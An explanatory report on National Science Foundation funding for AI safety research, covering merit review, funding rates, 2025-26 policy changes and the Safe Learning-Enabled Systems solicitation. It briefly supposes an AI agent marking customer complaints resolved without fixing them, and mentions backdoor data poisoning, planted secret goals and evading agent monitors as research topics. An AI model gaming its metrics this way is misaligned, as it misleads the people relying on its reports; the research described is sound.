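# National Science Foundation funding for safe and trustworthy AI research

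## What the National Science Foundation is and what it means by safe and trustworthy AI

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent agency of the US government that pays for research and education in most fields of science and engineering. This includes university work on making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A project might try to prove mathematically that a drone's controller never steers it into the ceiling, or study how an attacker could corrupt the data a chatbot learns from.

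Congress created NSF in 1950. NSF funds all fields of science and engineering, while other federal agencies fund science for a particular mission, such as health or defense. According to NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), the rulebook for applicants, the agency funds about 3,000 universities, school systems, companies and other organizations rather than running its own laboratories. It provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at colleges and universities. For fiscal year 2024, NSF expected to evaluate over 46,500 proposals and make over 12,900 awards.

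### Who can apply

Under the eligibility rules in the same guide, universities, nonprofit organizations and tribal nations can normally apply, and companies and state or local governments can apply in some cases. Every proposal names a principal investigator (PI), who leads the project and is responsible for it, and can name up to four co-PIs. The award goes to the organization, not the researcher, so an AI safety researcher with no employer has to find an institution willing to apply. Many AI safety groups are nonprofits and can apply themselves, unless the rules of a particular competition exclude them.

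NSF does not normally support research that requires security classification, or the development of commercial products. A safety researcher who wants to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon may run into classification rules, and would probably do better with another funder.

### From directorate to award

NSF has eight directorates, each responsible for a broad area such as biology or engineering. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) runs most of the AI research grants. Directorates used to consist of divisions, which older documents still mention. In December 2025 NSF began dissolving the divisions into clusters of sections, according to *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026), a notice from the American Educational Research Association. CISE's programs survived the change, according to *NSF Announces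 Reorganization* (2026), a University of Florida notice to its researchers. NSF's current list of units gives CISE six areas of work. The list does not name AI safety. Its closest reference is to research that lets intelligent technologies "operate safely and reliably", which falls under "Cyber, physical and intelligent systems".

A program is a line of funding for one subject. A program officer, an NSF scientist who knows the subject, runs its competitions and recommends which proposals to fund. Each competition opens with a solicitation (since 2026 also called a notice of funding opportunity), which sets the scope, budget and rules. A solicitation normally stays open for a limited period, and the proposals compete directly with one another. According to *Chapter I* of its guide, NSF issues a solicitation when it wants to depart from its general rules, for example by limiting how many proposals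 a university may send or by adding review criteria. Where the solicitation and the guide differ, applicants must follow the solicitation.

NSF is cutting its solicitations from over 200 to 100 or fewer, according to its *NSB OMB February 2026 briefing* (2026). In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, the agency's acting head, Stone (2026), added that competitions for discovery research would not have to address later-stage development, which other programs would take up. Fewer competitions will probably be written specifically for safety research, so more safety proposals will compete with those from computer science in general.

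NSF has also drafted a replacement for the guide, and public comment closed on August 24, 2026. It was still a draft in September, when Neely (2026) reported a federation of biology societies' objections to it in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*. Applicants should check which version is in force.

NSF funds a successful proposal through either a grant or a cooperative agreement, which differ in how closely NSF stays involved. With a grant, NSF pays up to an agreed sum, monitors progress and otherwise leaves the team to do what it proposed. A standard grant fixes the sum and the period at the outset, and NSF states no intention of paying more. A continuing grant covers a first period, usually a year, and NSF states that it intends to pay for further periods if it has the funds and the results warrant it.

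Most NSF awards are grants, but under a cooperative agreement NSF takes a substantial part in the project. It may require the team to get approval for milestones or particular decisions, and it may send reviewers during the work. It can suspend or end its support, but it does not take overall control or redirect the activities on its own. NSF typically uses these agreements for research centers and for projects whose direction is influenced by another agency or organization.

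### How much of the money goes to safety

NSF spends over $700 million on AI each year, according to *Super Intelligence*, its web page on AI research. Safety is only part of that total, which also covers basic research on AI, the use of AI to make discoveries in other sciences, and studies of how wide adoption affects the economy and society.

No official figure shows how much of the total is safety work, so anyone who wants an estimate has to go through the awards and decide which ones count. A strict count might include only Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program that NSF co-funded with Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures. A broader count would add security research, much of which protects computer systems that contain no AI, and a still broader one would add research on fairness, privacy and explanation. Careful estimates could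 differ by several times, so a figure for NSF's spending on AI safety means little without an explanation of what it includes.

### Four kinds of safety work

In February 2025 the University of Pennsylvania hosted a workshop for researchers funded through the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program and others who study AI safety. The participants had no single definition of safety. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) groups their definitions by whether they measure safety against the state of the system, an adversary, or the people who deal with the system. Participants agreed that context matters. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

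For an applicant it is more useful to draw the lines a little differently, because NSF's programs do.

A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car, has parts that were trained on data. Engineers call it safe if it stays out of a set of bad states, such as a collision. For example, researchers have studied ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from hitting other aircraft. A researcher writes down a property, say that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verification program then either proves that the property holds for every input in a given range or finds an input that violates it.

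Such proofs are hard to scale to large networks, and they depend on assumptions about the environment. Many properties also cannot be written as formulas. For example, nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers can settle for a probabilistic guarantee, meaning that the property holds with a certain probability. This is more feasible for complex systems, but it can miss rare events and may fail under distribution shift, when the data differs from the training data.

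**Trustworthiness** is the umbrella term for reliability, security, fairness, explainability and respect for privacy in AI. A project might build a tool that recommends treatments to doctors, explains its recommendations and warns when a patient differs from those in its training data. Alur and colleagues noted that every new patient might differ in that way. They also reported the view that a model should count as unsafe if it reaches the correct prediction for the wrong reasons.

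**Security against attackers.** An attacker tries to make the system fail, and researchers define safety relative to the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. For example, in a data-poisoning study, a team alters a small part of a robot's training data so that a special signal later triggers harmful behavior, then tests which defenses remove the trigger. Alur and colleagues considered this kind of attack underexplored for robots and for AI agents that use software tools.

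**Alignment and catastrophic-risk research.** Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Even without an attacker, a model can pick up an unwanted aim from its training. In one possible project, one team would train a model toward a secret goal, and a second team would try to discover the goal by studying the model's inner workings. Catastrophic-risk-motivated research is safety research motivated mainly by the chance that advanced AI causes very large or irreversible harm. The workshop participants also spoke of "catastrophic failures", but they mostly meant smaller failures of a particular system in a particular setting, up to the scale of a fleet of cars that all make the same unsafe choice.

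One project can belong to two of these kinds. For example, a researcher may have a network *f* that reads road signs and a photograph *x₀* of a stop sign, and want to prove that *f(x) = f(x₀)* for every *x* in a set *S* of altered versions of the photograph. This would mean that no alteration in the set changes the network's answer. If *S* contains the effects of fog up to some density, the project concerns the safety of a learning-enabled system. If *S* contains every sticker of a certain size that a vandal could put on the sign, the project concerns security. The proof method may be nearly the same, and the PI has some freedom to choose which program to approach. Describing *S* is the hard part in both cases. Alur and colleagues observed that much robustness research uses small, artificial changes to the pixels, which are a poor match for weather or vandalism.

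The researchers NSF had already funded shaped this view. Most investigators in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computers that run physical machinery, so the organizers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. In the older fields, a safety problem usually starts from a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. Concerns about the aims a future system might acquire are much harder to state that way.

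Alur and colleagues also argued for public funding on the grounds that industry gives safety less priority because its value is hard to turn into revenue. This argument is more convincing for slow foundational work than for work such as stopping users from using prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, which companies have their own reasons to do.

### Why NSF now writes "super intelligence"

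On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which appears on the White House's page *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on websites, in reports and in other documents that are not statutes. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the term but not its definition. SI covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Existing grants, contracts and regulations keep their wording.

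Outside government, "super intelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) pointed out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NSF now writes that it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s, using the term to mean ordinary AI research.

The changeover is incomplete. CISE has an area called "Computing and SI foundations", and NSF has announced funding connected with a "Presidential SI Challenge", but the link for finding SI funding on NSF's page searches for "artificial intelligence". Applicants should try both terms. The definition may also change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That period ended on November 28, and Congress would still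 have to enact any new text.

A call for super intelligence research covers AI research in general. Proposals on superintelligence in the older sense, such as how to control machines smarter than people, get no special priority for funding.

### Which route takes which work

The table gives the nearest match for each kind of work. AI Forge is NSF's joint program with DARPA, the US military's research agency. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot provides computing time, models and data.

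| Kind of work | NSF route |
|---|---|
| Safety of learning-enabled systems | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (calls in 2023 and 2024); standing programs in computing and formal methods |
| Trustworthiness, including fairness and explanation | National AI Research Institutes; programs paid for jointly with Amazon and with foundations |
| Security against attackers | Standing security program; AI Forge, for the robustness of AI models |
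| Alignment and catastrophic-risk research | AI Forge, for interpretability and control; standing computing programs, for questions framed as basic research |
| Any of these, where the team lacks computing power | NAIRR pilot |

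## How a proposal is reviewed and decided

NSF allocates about 90% of its research funding by competitive merit review, according to AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers. Outside experts advise NSF staff, who make the decisions. Suppose a PI wants to build a monitor for AI agents that write and run code. The monitor would read each action before the agent takes it and block harmful ones, such as deleting a database. The PI's university submits the proposal to a CISE program, requesting three years of support.

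### From submission to decision

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF's solicitation for the program of the same name, includes the agency's standard description of how it reviews proposals. NSF first checks that the proposal follows the rules. If the required Broader Impacts section is missing, for example, NSF can return the proposal without review, and the PI gets no expert feedback on the idea.

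A program officer then reads the proposal and chooses reviewers, traditionally three to ten people from outside NSF. Some are ad hoc reviewers, who read the proposal on their own and send in comments. Others sit on a panel that meets to compare a batch of proposals. The PI may suggest people who should or should not review the proposal, but the program officer does not have to agree.

The choice of reviewers can matter a great deal because AI safety is an unsettled field. An expert in formal verification might want a proof that a monitor never misses a harmful action, while an expert in language models might accept measurements of how often it does. NSF also avoids reviewers with conflicts of interest, which in a small field could rule out many of the people who know the subject best. A PI with a new kind of project should therefore suggest reviewers.

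Each reviewer writes comments on the proposal and rates it from Poor to Excellent. Monmouth University told its researchers that a panelist typically reads five to fifteen proposals, often over two weeks. The panel then sorts the proposals into four groups: Highly Competitive, Competitive, Low Competitive and Not Recommended. It also writes a summary of its discussion of each proposal, which the PI later receives.

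The program officer considers the reviewers' advice but does not have to follow it. At CISE, the program officers who ran the panels make their recommendations, and then a group of related programs discusses the competitive proposals from all its panels, according to slides that Virginia Tech hosts from a 2024 workshop for applicants. A monitoring proposal that did well on a software panel may therefore have to compete with robotics proposals that other reviewers rated.

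The program officer recommends an award or a rejection to the division director, who acts on the recommendation. (NSF has been dissolving its divisions, but its instructions to staff in December 2025 still used the title.) NSF aims to give applicants an answer within six months, measured from the deadline or the date the proposal arrives, whichever is later, to the date the division director acts. Large or complex proposals and proposals from organizations new to NSF can take longer.

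After a favorable answer, the grants office still has to check the budget and the applicant's finances before NSF makes an award. Only a grants officer can commit NSF's money, so a PI who hires someone after an encouraging call from the program officer does so at their own risk.

Whatever the decision, the PI receives an explanation and the full text of the reviews, without the reviewers' names.

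### What reviewers look for

Reviewers judge every proposal on Intellectual Merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and Broader Impacts (its potential to benefit society). A proposal has to do well on both. NSF gives reviewers five questions to consider under each criterion. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program also had its own criteria.

Reviewers start with what the project could contribute to knowledge and to society. The social benefit of a working monitor for AI agents is easy to explain, but its contribution to knowledge is less obvious. A monitor built for one company's current agent could be obsolete before the grant ends, and a reviewer might fairly call it product development. The principal investigator would do better to study which harmful actions monitors miss and why, because the answer might also apply to later agents.

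Broader impacts can come from the research itself or from activities that accompany it. NSF's examples in 2023 included better national security, a stronger technical workforce, public engagement with science and partnerships with industry. NSF does not expect a small project to measure its own effect on society, and thinks such effects are often better assessed across many projects. But the PI must set clear goals, describe specific activities and plan how to document their results. Releasing the monitor as free software would be easy to document. The benefits of research motivated by catastrophic risk are harder to document, since the main one would be that a disaster does not happen. The PI probably needs to offer a nearer-term benefit as well.

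Reviewers also consider how far the project explores "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts", which favors new methods over checks of old ones. Suppose another team wants to test whether an existing monitor still works on twenty newer agents. The result would be useful to anyone who relies on that monitor, but the proposal contains hardly any new concepts. It would look stronger if the team first developed a theory of when monitors fail, then tested it on the twenty agents.

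Reviewers also consider whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success. The workshop slides suggest that applicants ask what the "midterm and final 'exams'" of their project would be, a question from George Heilmeier, a former director of DARPA. Safety projects need to choose these tests carefully because overall accuracy can be misleading. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful, a monitor that never blocks anything is right 99.9% of the time, so a promise of "99% accuracy" doesn't show that a monitor works. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would stop nine or ten harmful actions a day, but also about 100 harmless ones, which users might not tolerate. A good plan would set a target for each kind of error and have someone outside the team write the test cases, so that the PI cannot tune the monitor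 to them.

Research on whether a model has hidden aims is harder to assess. If a method finds nothing, the model may have no hidden aim, or the method may be too weak to find one. The principal investigator can test the method by training a known aim into a model and checking whether the method detects it, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

The remaining questions concern the team's qualifications and resources. A safety researcher whose best work appeared in blog posts, or stayed inside a company, may look less qualified than a professor who knows the subject less well. Adding a co-PI with an academic record could help. The monitoring project also needs computing time and agents to test. If the PI plans to use a company's model, reviewers will want to know who has agreed to provide access, and perhaps what the team will do if the company withdraws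 it.

Reviewers also look at the data management plan. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), which took effect on December 8, 2025, requires researchers to share all the data behind a publication when it comes out and to justify any exception in the plan. This creates an unusual problem for safety projects. The monitoring project, for example, would produce a collection of ways to get harmful actions past a monitor. If the PI wants to keep some of them private, the proposal should explain why.

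### How many proposals succeed

NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, for a funding rate of about 19%, according to its *Budget, Performance and Financial Reporting*. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives lower estimated totals but the same overall rate, and a rate of 18% for research grants alone. The median research grant paid $154,200 a year, and grants lasted three years on average. In fiscal year 2021, the overall funding rate was 26%, according to Seger (2023), *Recent Report Highlights Trends for NSF Awards*.

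The budget request gives no funding rate for CISE. NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) has rates for each directorate, but they date from before funding rates fell. A PI can look for more recent figures on NSF's online dashboard, NSF by the Numbers.

The number of awards has dropped sharply. Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) counts about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, slightly more than NSF's own figure, probably because the count includes some renewals and grants that moved between institutions. It was the lowest number since 1985, and the average for the previous four years was about 11,380, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Zhang (2026) reported that, with less than a month of fiscal year 2026 left, NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years.

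Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, close to the $8.83 billion of the year before, so a smaller budget does not explain the drop in new awards. One likely cause is NSF's shift toward standard grants, which commit the whole sum at the start, and away from continuing grants, which commit it in stages. In a memorandum on December 1, 2025, NSF (2025) told program officers to keep preferring standard grants. A program with $60 million for new three-year projects that cost $600,000 each could start 100 of them with standard grants. With continuing grants that commit $200,000 a year, it could start 300, but it would then owe them most of its budget for the next two years. The shift therefore lowers the number of new awards at first, and the effect should fade as old commitments run out.

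The rate could fall much further. The White House asked Congress for $3.96 billion in regular funding for NSF in fiscal year 2027, which would cut CISE's budget from $933 million in 2025 to $346 million. NSF estimated that at that level it could fund 8% of all proposals and 7% of research grant proposals. But the White House had asked for a similar sum for 2026, and Congress more than doubled it, so 8% is not a reliable forecast.

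### What the program officer's discretion decides

Suppose a program receives 100 proposals, and its panels rate 10 as Highly Competitive, 25 as Competitive and 65 lower. These counts are made up, but the funding rates in the table come from NSF.

| Panel's rating | Funded at the 2021 rate (26%) | Funded at the 2025 rate (19%) | Funded at the rate in the 2027 request (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Competitive (10 proposals) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
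| Competitive (25 proposals) | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Lower (65 proposals) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is based on the assumption that the program officer never passes over a higher group for a lower one, which NSF's rules do not require. Even under that assumption, at the 2025 rate the program officer has to choose 9 of the 25 Competitive proposals. Reviewers have already judged all 25 to be good, so the program officer chooses on other grounds. The program officer might prefer a subject that the program has not yet funded, or a cheaper project that leaves money for another. If the program already supports three projects on proving properties of neural networks, the monitoring proposal may have an advantage over a fourth.

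Program officers' discretion probably matters more for safety proposals than for most others. In an established field, reviewers agree on what good work looks like, so a proposal can get high ratings from all of them. A proposal about the aims of future AI systems is more likely to excite one reviewer and baffle another, and to end up in the middle group. A program officer can decline a proposal in that group without contradicting the reviewers, so its funding may depend on whether the officer understands the problem well enough to recommend it. Solicitations list program officers' contact details, and a PI should talk to one of them before writing the proposal.

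A university's overhead can now also affect the decision. *The Last of the Twelve*, a post by the grant-advising company Granted AI, describes a new clause in NSF's 2026 funding notices that lets NSF prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates when proposals are otherwise equal after merit review. The indirect cost rate is the percentage that a university adds for buildings and administration. A PI has little control over this rate, which the university negotiates with the government.

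### What changed in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, NSF had fewer staff and a backlog of unreviewed proposals. A 43-day government shutdown had forced it to cancel review panels, and it still had to commit as much of its fiscal year 2026 money as possible by September 30, 2026. Its budget for staff and operations fell from $448 million to $355 million. *NSF's Quiet Revolution* (Cummings, 2026), on Granted AI's blog, reports that the agency has lost a third of its program officers. NSF gave no number in its December memorandum, but it attributed several changes in merit review to its "reduced workforce."

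The most important change was that the minimum number of reviews fell from three to two. Program officers could already use fewer than three if they justified it in writing. An NSF employee, including the program officer in charge of the proposal, may now write one of the two reviews. Under the memorandum, this is allowed only in rare cases when NSF cannot get two outside reviews. The official notice is looser. In it, NSF explained that staff could write one of the reviews, but the sentence it added to its guide does not limit this to rare cases.

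Two reviews is the minimum, and many proposals will get more. The average in fiscal year 2025 was about 4.5 per proposal. If reviewers judge independently, the random error in their average rating shrinks with the square root of their number, so the error with two reviews is 1.5 times as large as with 4.5 (√(4.5/2) = 1.5). The larger error hardly matters for an outstanding or a hopeless proposal, but it does for the 25 in the middle of the example. A single hostile reviewer can also do more harm to a proposal with a controversial premise when there is only one other reviewer.

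NSF also made panel discussion less common. Program officers could already decline low-rated proposals without a discussion, and NSF strongly encouraged them to do so in the memorandum. They can now also recommend an award without one if the individual reviews support it. NSF removed panelists' right to ask for a discussion of a proposal that the program officer had set aside. This could hurt unusual safety work, because a panelist who thinks the others have misunderstood a proposal on hidden aims in AI systems now needs the program officer's agreement to argue for it. In practice, NSF may discuss more proposals than the new rules require. FASEB, the federation of biology societies, reported that one directorate asks for at least two external reviews and uses its panels to discuss proposals whose scores vary.

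Applicants will get less feedback. Most panel summaries should now be no longer than five sentences and need not comment on each criterion. The PI still receives the individual reviews, but may not find out how the panel weighed them against each other.

NSF may return more proposals without review. It told program officers to return all proposals that break the rules and to use automated tools to find them. A proposal can now also be returned if it does not contain enough for reviewers to judge. One that spends most of its pages on why advanced AI is dangerous, and only a few on what the team will do, might now be returned without an outside expert reading it.

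NSF banned local policies that cut every budget by the same percentage to fund more projects. It may fund fewer projects as a result, but successful applicants are more likely to get the amount they asked for.

Some changes follow from Executive Order 14332, on oversight of federal grantmaking, which President Trump issued in August 2025. In a passage about conference grants, NSF's memorandum says that the Chief Science Officer must still give final approval to award recommendations, so that they comply with the order. The wording suggests that other awards need this approval too. According to AERA, the heads of the directorates now report to the same officer. A safety proposal can therefore satisfy its reviewers, the program officer and the division director and still need approval from someone further from the subject. The order also led NSF to postpone a new edition of its guide for applicants,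 so it made its December changes through a separate notice.

The National Science Board (2026), which sets NSF's policies, recommended that the agency pursue renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits". The Board wanted to keep two criteria and refine their definitions. In its survey, 96% of NSF staff found it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, but little more than half said the same of Broader Impacts. If the staff who run the competitions are unsure, outside reviewers probably are too, so a safety PI has reason to explain the social benefit explicitly. The Board also wanted reviewers from a wider range of disciplines and employers, which could bring in more people from AI companies and nonprofits, where much of the expertise on alignment is. COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* adds that the Board asked NSF to clarify how its awards as a whole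 fit the agency's strategy, which might make program officers' choices among good proposals easier to predict.

### The Office of Metascience

Metascience is the study of how science works, including which funding methods produce the best results. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed NSF to consider alternatives to its usual ways of reviewing and funding research. NSF and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, then agreed to design and run experiments on NSF's funding methods.

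On October 8, 2026, NSF announced that it was setting up an Office of Metascience. The office will test new methods of review and funding, study how researchers respond, and publish its experiments and findings. NSF had not yet advertised for someone to lead it.

The April budget request, which called the planned office a Metascience Unit, mentioned trying fast grants, offered alongside longer ones, and the "golden ticket". A golden ticket usually lets each reviewer pick one proposal for funding even if the other reviewers dislike it. If the monitoring proposal got one Excellent and two Fairs, its average would normally be too low for funding, but the reviewer who rated it Excellent could use a golden ticket to fund it. NSF has a related aim for pilots it announced the previous winter. The University of Kentucky quoted the agency as wanting to "surface unconventional proposals" that panels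 seeking consensus may not advance.

Golden tickets could help safety research that divides reviewers, but they could also lead NSF to fund ideas that most reviewers rejected for good reason. To find out which happens more often, NSF would have to compare the results of projects chosen this way with those of projects chosen by panels, which would take several years.

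## Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: what a proposal had to contain

In February 2023 NSF opened a competition, partly paid for by private funders, for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. The solicitation, NSF 23-562, offered $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines on May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024. It is now archived and closed to applications, but it is still worth reading because NSF explained in it what would count as evidence that an AI system is safe.

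### The grants and who could apply

NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years and Synergy grants of $800,001 to $1.5 million for up to four years. In each round it planned to fund up to five Foundation and four Synergy projects. Funding all nine at the maximum would use exactly the $10 million set aside for the round. A Foundation project at the maximum would get about $267,000 a year and a Synergy project $375,000, both well above NSF's recent median of $154,200.

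Universities and nonprofits directly associated with research or education could apply, but companies could not. A researcher could join only one proposal per round, even as a consultant, and could hold at most two awards over the life of the program. These limits probably spread the money over more teams, but they also prevented the few experts on the inner workings of language models from advising more than one team per round.

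### What the partners paid and what they could see

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to research teams, and classed it under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures on its giving, and no other payment by either partner is known, so the $5 million was probably their joint contribution. That would leave NSF paying $15 million, though the solicitation gives only the total. Another NSF solicitation, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, does give the partner's share, with NSF and the Simons Foundation each planning to pay up to $20 million toward two institutes.

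NSF ran the review and made the decisions. The partners could observe the review and read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed. NSF also gave the partners information from the teams' annual and final reports. Nobody employed by either partner could take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

If $5 million was the whole contribution, NSF put in three dollars for every dollar from its partners. Open Philanthropy also learned which academics wanted to work on safety, including those NSF turned down, and did not have to organize the review. In return, it gave up the choice of projects, which it kept when it funded researchers directly. In January 2024, the month of the second deadline, it recommended $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal models of their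 users and of themselves, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024). A direct grant works better for a funder with a particular question in mind, while going through NSF makes more sense for drawing professors into a new field, since they already know how to apply there and their universities value the grants.

NSF gained money but gave up some of the privacy of its review process. It removes names from written reviews, but that does little to hide the identity of a panelist who speaks in front of an observer. A reviewer who hoped for future funding from Open Philanthropy might have been less frank about a project it was likely to favor. Applicants had to let a private funder read their unpublished ideas, though this could have helped rejected teams.

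### How the program came about

In early 2022, people concerned about AI risk tried to make it a topic in a different NSF program, the Convergence Accelerator. NSF had asked the public to suggest topics for 2023, and *Help expand funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recruited volunteers to submit coordinated suggestions. The post quoted Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher whose NSF grant had followed a similar campaign on disinformation.

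Several readers objected. One expected the reviewers to have "many prestigious qualifications" but little understanding of the problem, and thought the money would go to academics who relabeled their existing work as safety. Another thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good, arguing that private money for AI safety was already plentiful and that people had had bad experiences with government-funded research. An organizer replied that some waste was acceptable in exchange for more good research.

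Safe Learning-Enabled Systems came about separately. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced the program "after a year of negotiation" and described Open Philanthropy's support as essential. The Center for AI Safety (2023), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, wrote in its annual review that it had "helped initiate and advise" the fund. In their report on the 2025 workshop for the program's researchers, Alur and colleagues instead said that the safety of autonomous control systems and robots prompted the program. Both accounts may be true, since a nonprofit can propose a program that NSF staff want for their own reasons.

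No public account names the people who drafted the solicitation, but its text is consistent with input from both alignment research and control engineering. The introduction includes concerns from alignment research, such as "unknown unknowns" and reverse-engineering the internal logic of a trained model. The later rules for proposals use terms from control engineering, such as specifications, environmental assumptions and validation. According to GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*, NSF aimed to bring to software the kind of safety culture that civil engineering already has.

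### The four required sections

NSF wanted AI systems to be certified for specific conditions, much as a civil engineer certifies a bridge for a certain load. Each proposal needed four sections headed Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. NSF would return a proposal without review if any of them was missing, and reviewers used the same four headings as extra criteria. These sections, the Broader Impacts section and the rest of the research plan had to fit into 15 pages.

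Suppose a team wants to fly a small drone under bridges to look for cracks. One neural network estimates the distance to the concrete from camera images, and a second one steers. A safety monitor takes over and backs the drone away when it gets too close.

Under Components, the team would describe these parts and explain why they suit the task. A reviewer might ask why the drone needs a neural network to judge distance when laser scanners exist. The team could answer that a scanner would be too heavy for a drone this small.

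Under Rationale, it would explain in plain language what "safe" means for the whole system and why that matters. "The drone never touches the bridge" is clear, but the team could not honestly guarantee it. A better version would be that in daylight, with wind below 10 meters per second, the drone comes within one meter of the bridge on at most one flight in 1,000. If *d(t)* is the distance to the bridge at time *t*, the team has to show that

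P(*d(t)* < 1 meter at some time during a flight) ≤ 0.001

for flights under those conditions. NSF asked for definitions that were precise and accounted for error bounds, or else for an empirical definition of safety.

The property also had to be "end-to-end", meaning it had to cover the whole system. Suppose the team proves that its monitor always keeps the drone clear as long as the distance estimate is wrong by less than half a meter. The chance of coming too close is then no greater than the chance that the estimate is off by half a meter or more at some point in the flight. If that happens on one flight in 50, the proof is still correct, but the team can promise only a failure rate of at most one in 50 flights, which is 20 times its target. To do better, it has to improve the camera network or make the monitor less dependent on it.

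The Safety Plan covered the assumptions about the environment and the technique, whether automatic or involving a person, for establishing how far the safety property holds. Strong assumptions make a proof easier but the result less useful. For example, a guarantee that holds only in still air would be of little use under a real bridge. NSF wanted "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" test conditions and better ways to notice hazards that nobody had listed, such as a net that repair workers have hung under the bridge.

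Under Validation, the team would plan how to check its claims through simulation, prototypes and work with an actual system, which could be scaled down. NSF specified "rigorous (as opposed to ad-hoc)" testing. Making 50 flights without trouble would show very little, because even a drone that fails on one flight in 20 would get through 50 flights about 8% of the time. If the drone fails on one flight in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* flights is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only after about 3,000 flights. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation, with enough real flights to check that the simulator is realistic. A Synergy team had to plan experiments on an actual system, or NSF would return its proposal without review.

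NSF did not require mathematical proof. It accepted analysis backed by experiments, and it acknowledged that checking a learned component on all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research* described the goal as "completely safe software", which is much more than the solicitation required. But NSF did want general methods, so a safer bridge-inspection drone alone would probably not have been enough. The drone team would also have had to explain how its approach could work for other machines.

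These requirements partly answer the worry about relabeling. A professor could not just add the word "safety" to an old project, because the proposal needed a safety property, assumptions and tests. But researchers in control theory and formal verification already wrote that way, and most of the people NSF funded came from such fields. Applicants also learned the solicitation's language quickly. The abstract of one funded project, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats a sentence from the solicitation about fixed test sets nearly word for word. The abstract appears on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. Such repetition is common in grant writing and isn't evidence about the project's quality.

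### What was in scope

NSF's open-ended list of notions of safety included robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behavior in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes. The systems could be cars, medical devices, financial software or general-purpose models that other people build on, including large language models.

NSF also wanted to prevent a failure it called "competently achieving unintended objectives". Say a company trains an AI agent to resolve customer complaints quickly, and the agent learns to mark them as resolved without fixing anything. The agent does not crash, and it scores very well on the company's measure of speed. This is a small case of the alignment problem. NSF grouped this kind of failure with other "silent failures", such as a model that reports high confidence about inputs unlike its training data.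 NSF (2023) repeated the phrase when it invited applicants to a webinar that April, so the wording was probably deliberate.

Still, the phrase appears only in the introduction, and the passage on inspecting the inside of models appears only in the introduction and the opening summary. Neither is in the detailed description of what a proposal had to do. An applicant could cite them to show that a project belonged in the program, but would then have to meet requirements better suited to drones.

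NSF excluded four kinds of work:

- applying existing machine learning methods without dealing with safety characteristics such as robustness or uncertainty;
- studying a learning-enabled system without also focusing on its safety;
- making a system safer mainly as a by-product of better scores on ordinary measures, such as accuracy;
- securing a system against adversaries.

The LessWrong post's author took the rule on by-products to bar research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning safety work that also helps developers build more powerful AI. A commenter replied that the rule was narrower and might still allow work that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or tools that are more useful for building AI than for making it safe. The commenter was right. NSF asked where the safety benefit came from but set no limit on what else the research might make possible, so the rule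 did little to keep safety research from speeding up AI development.

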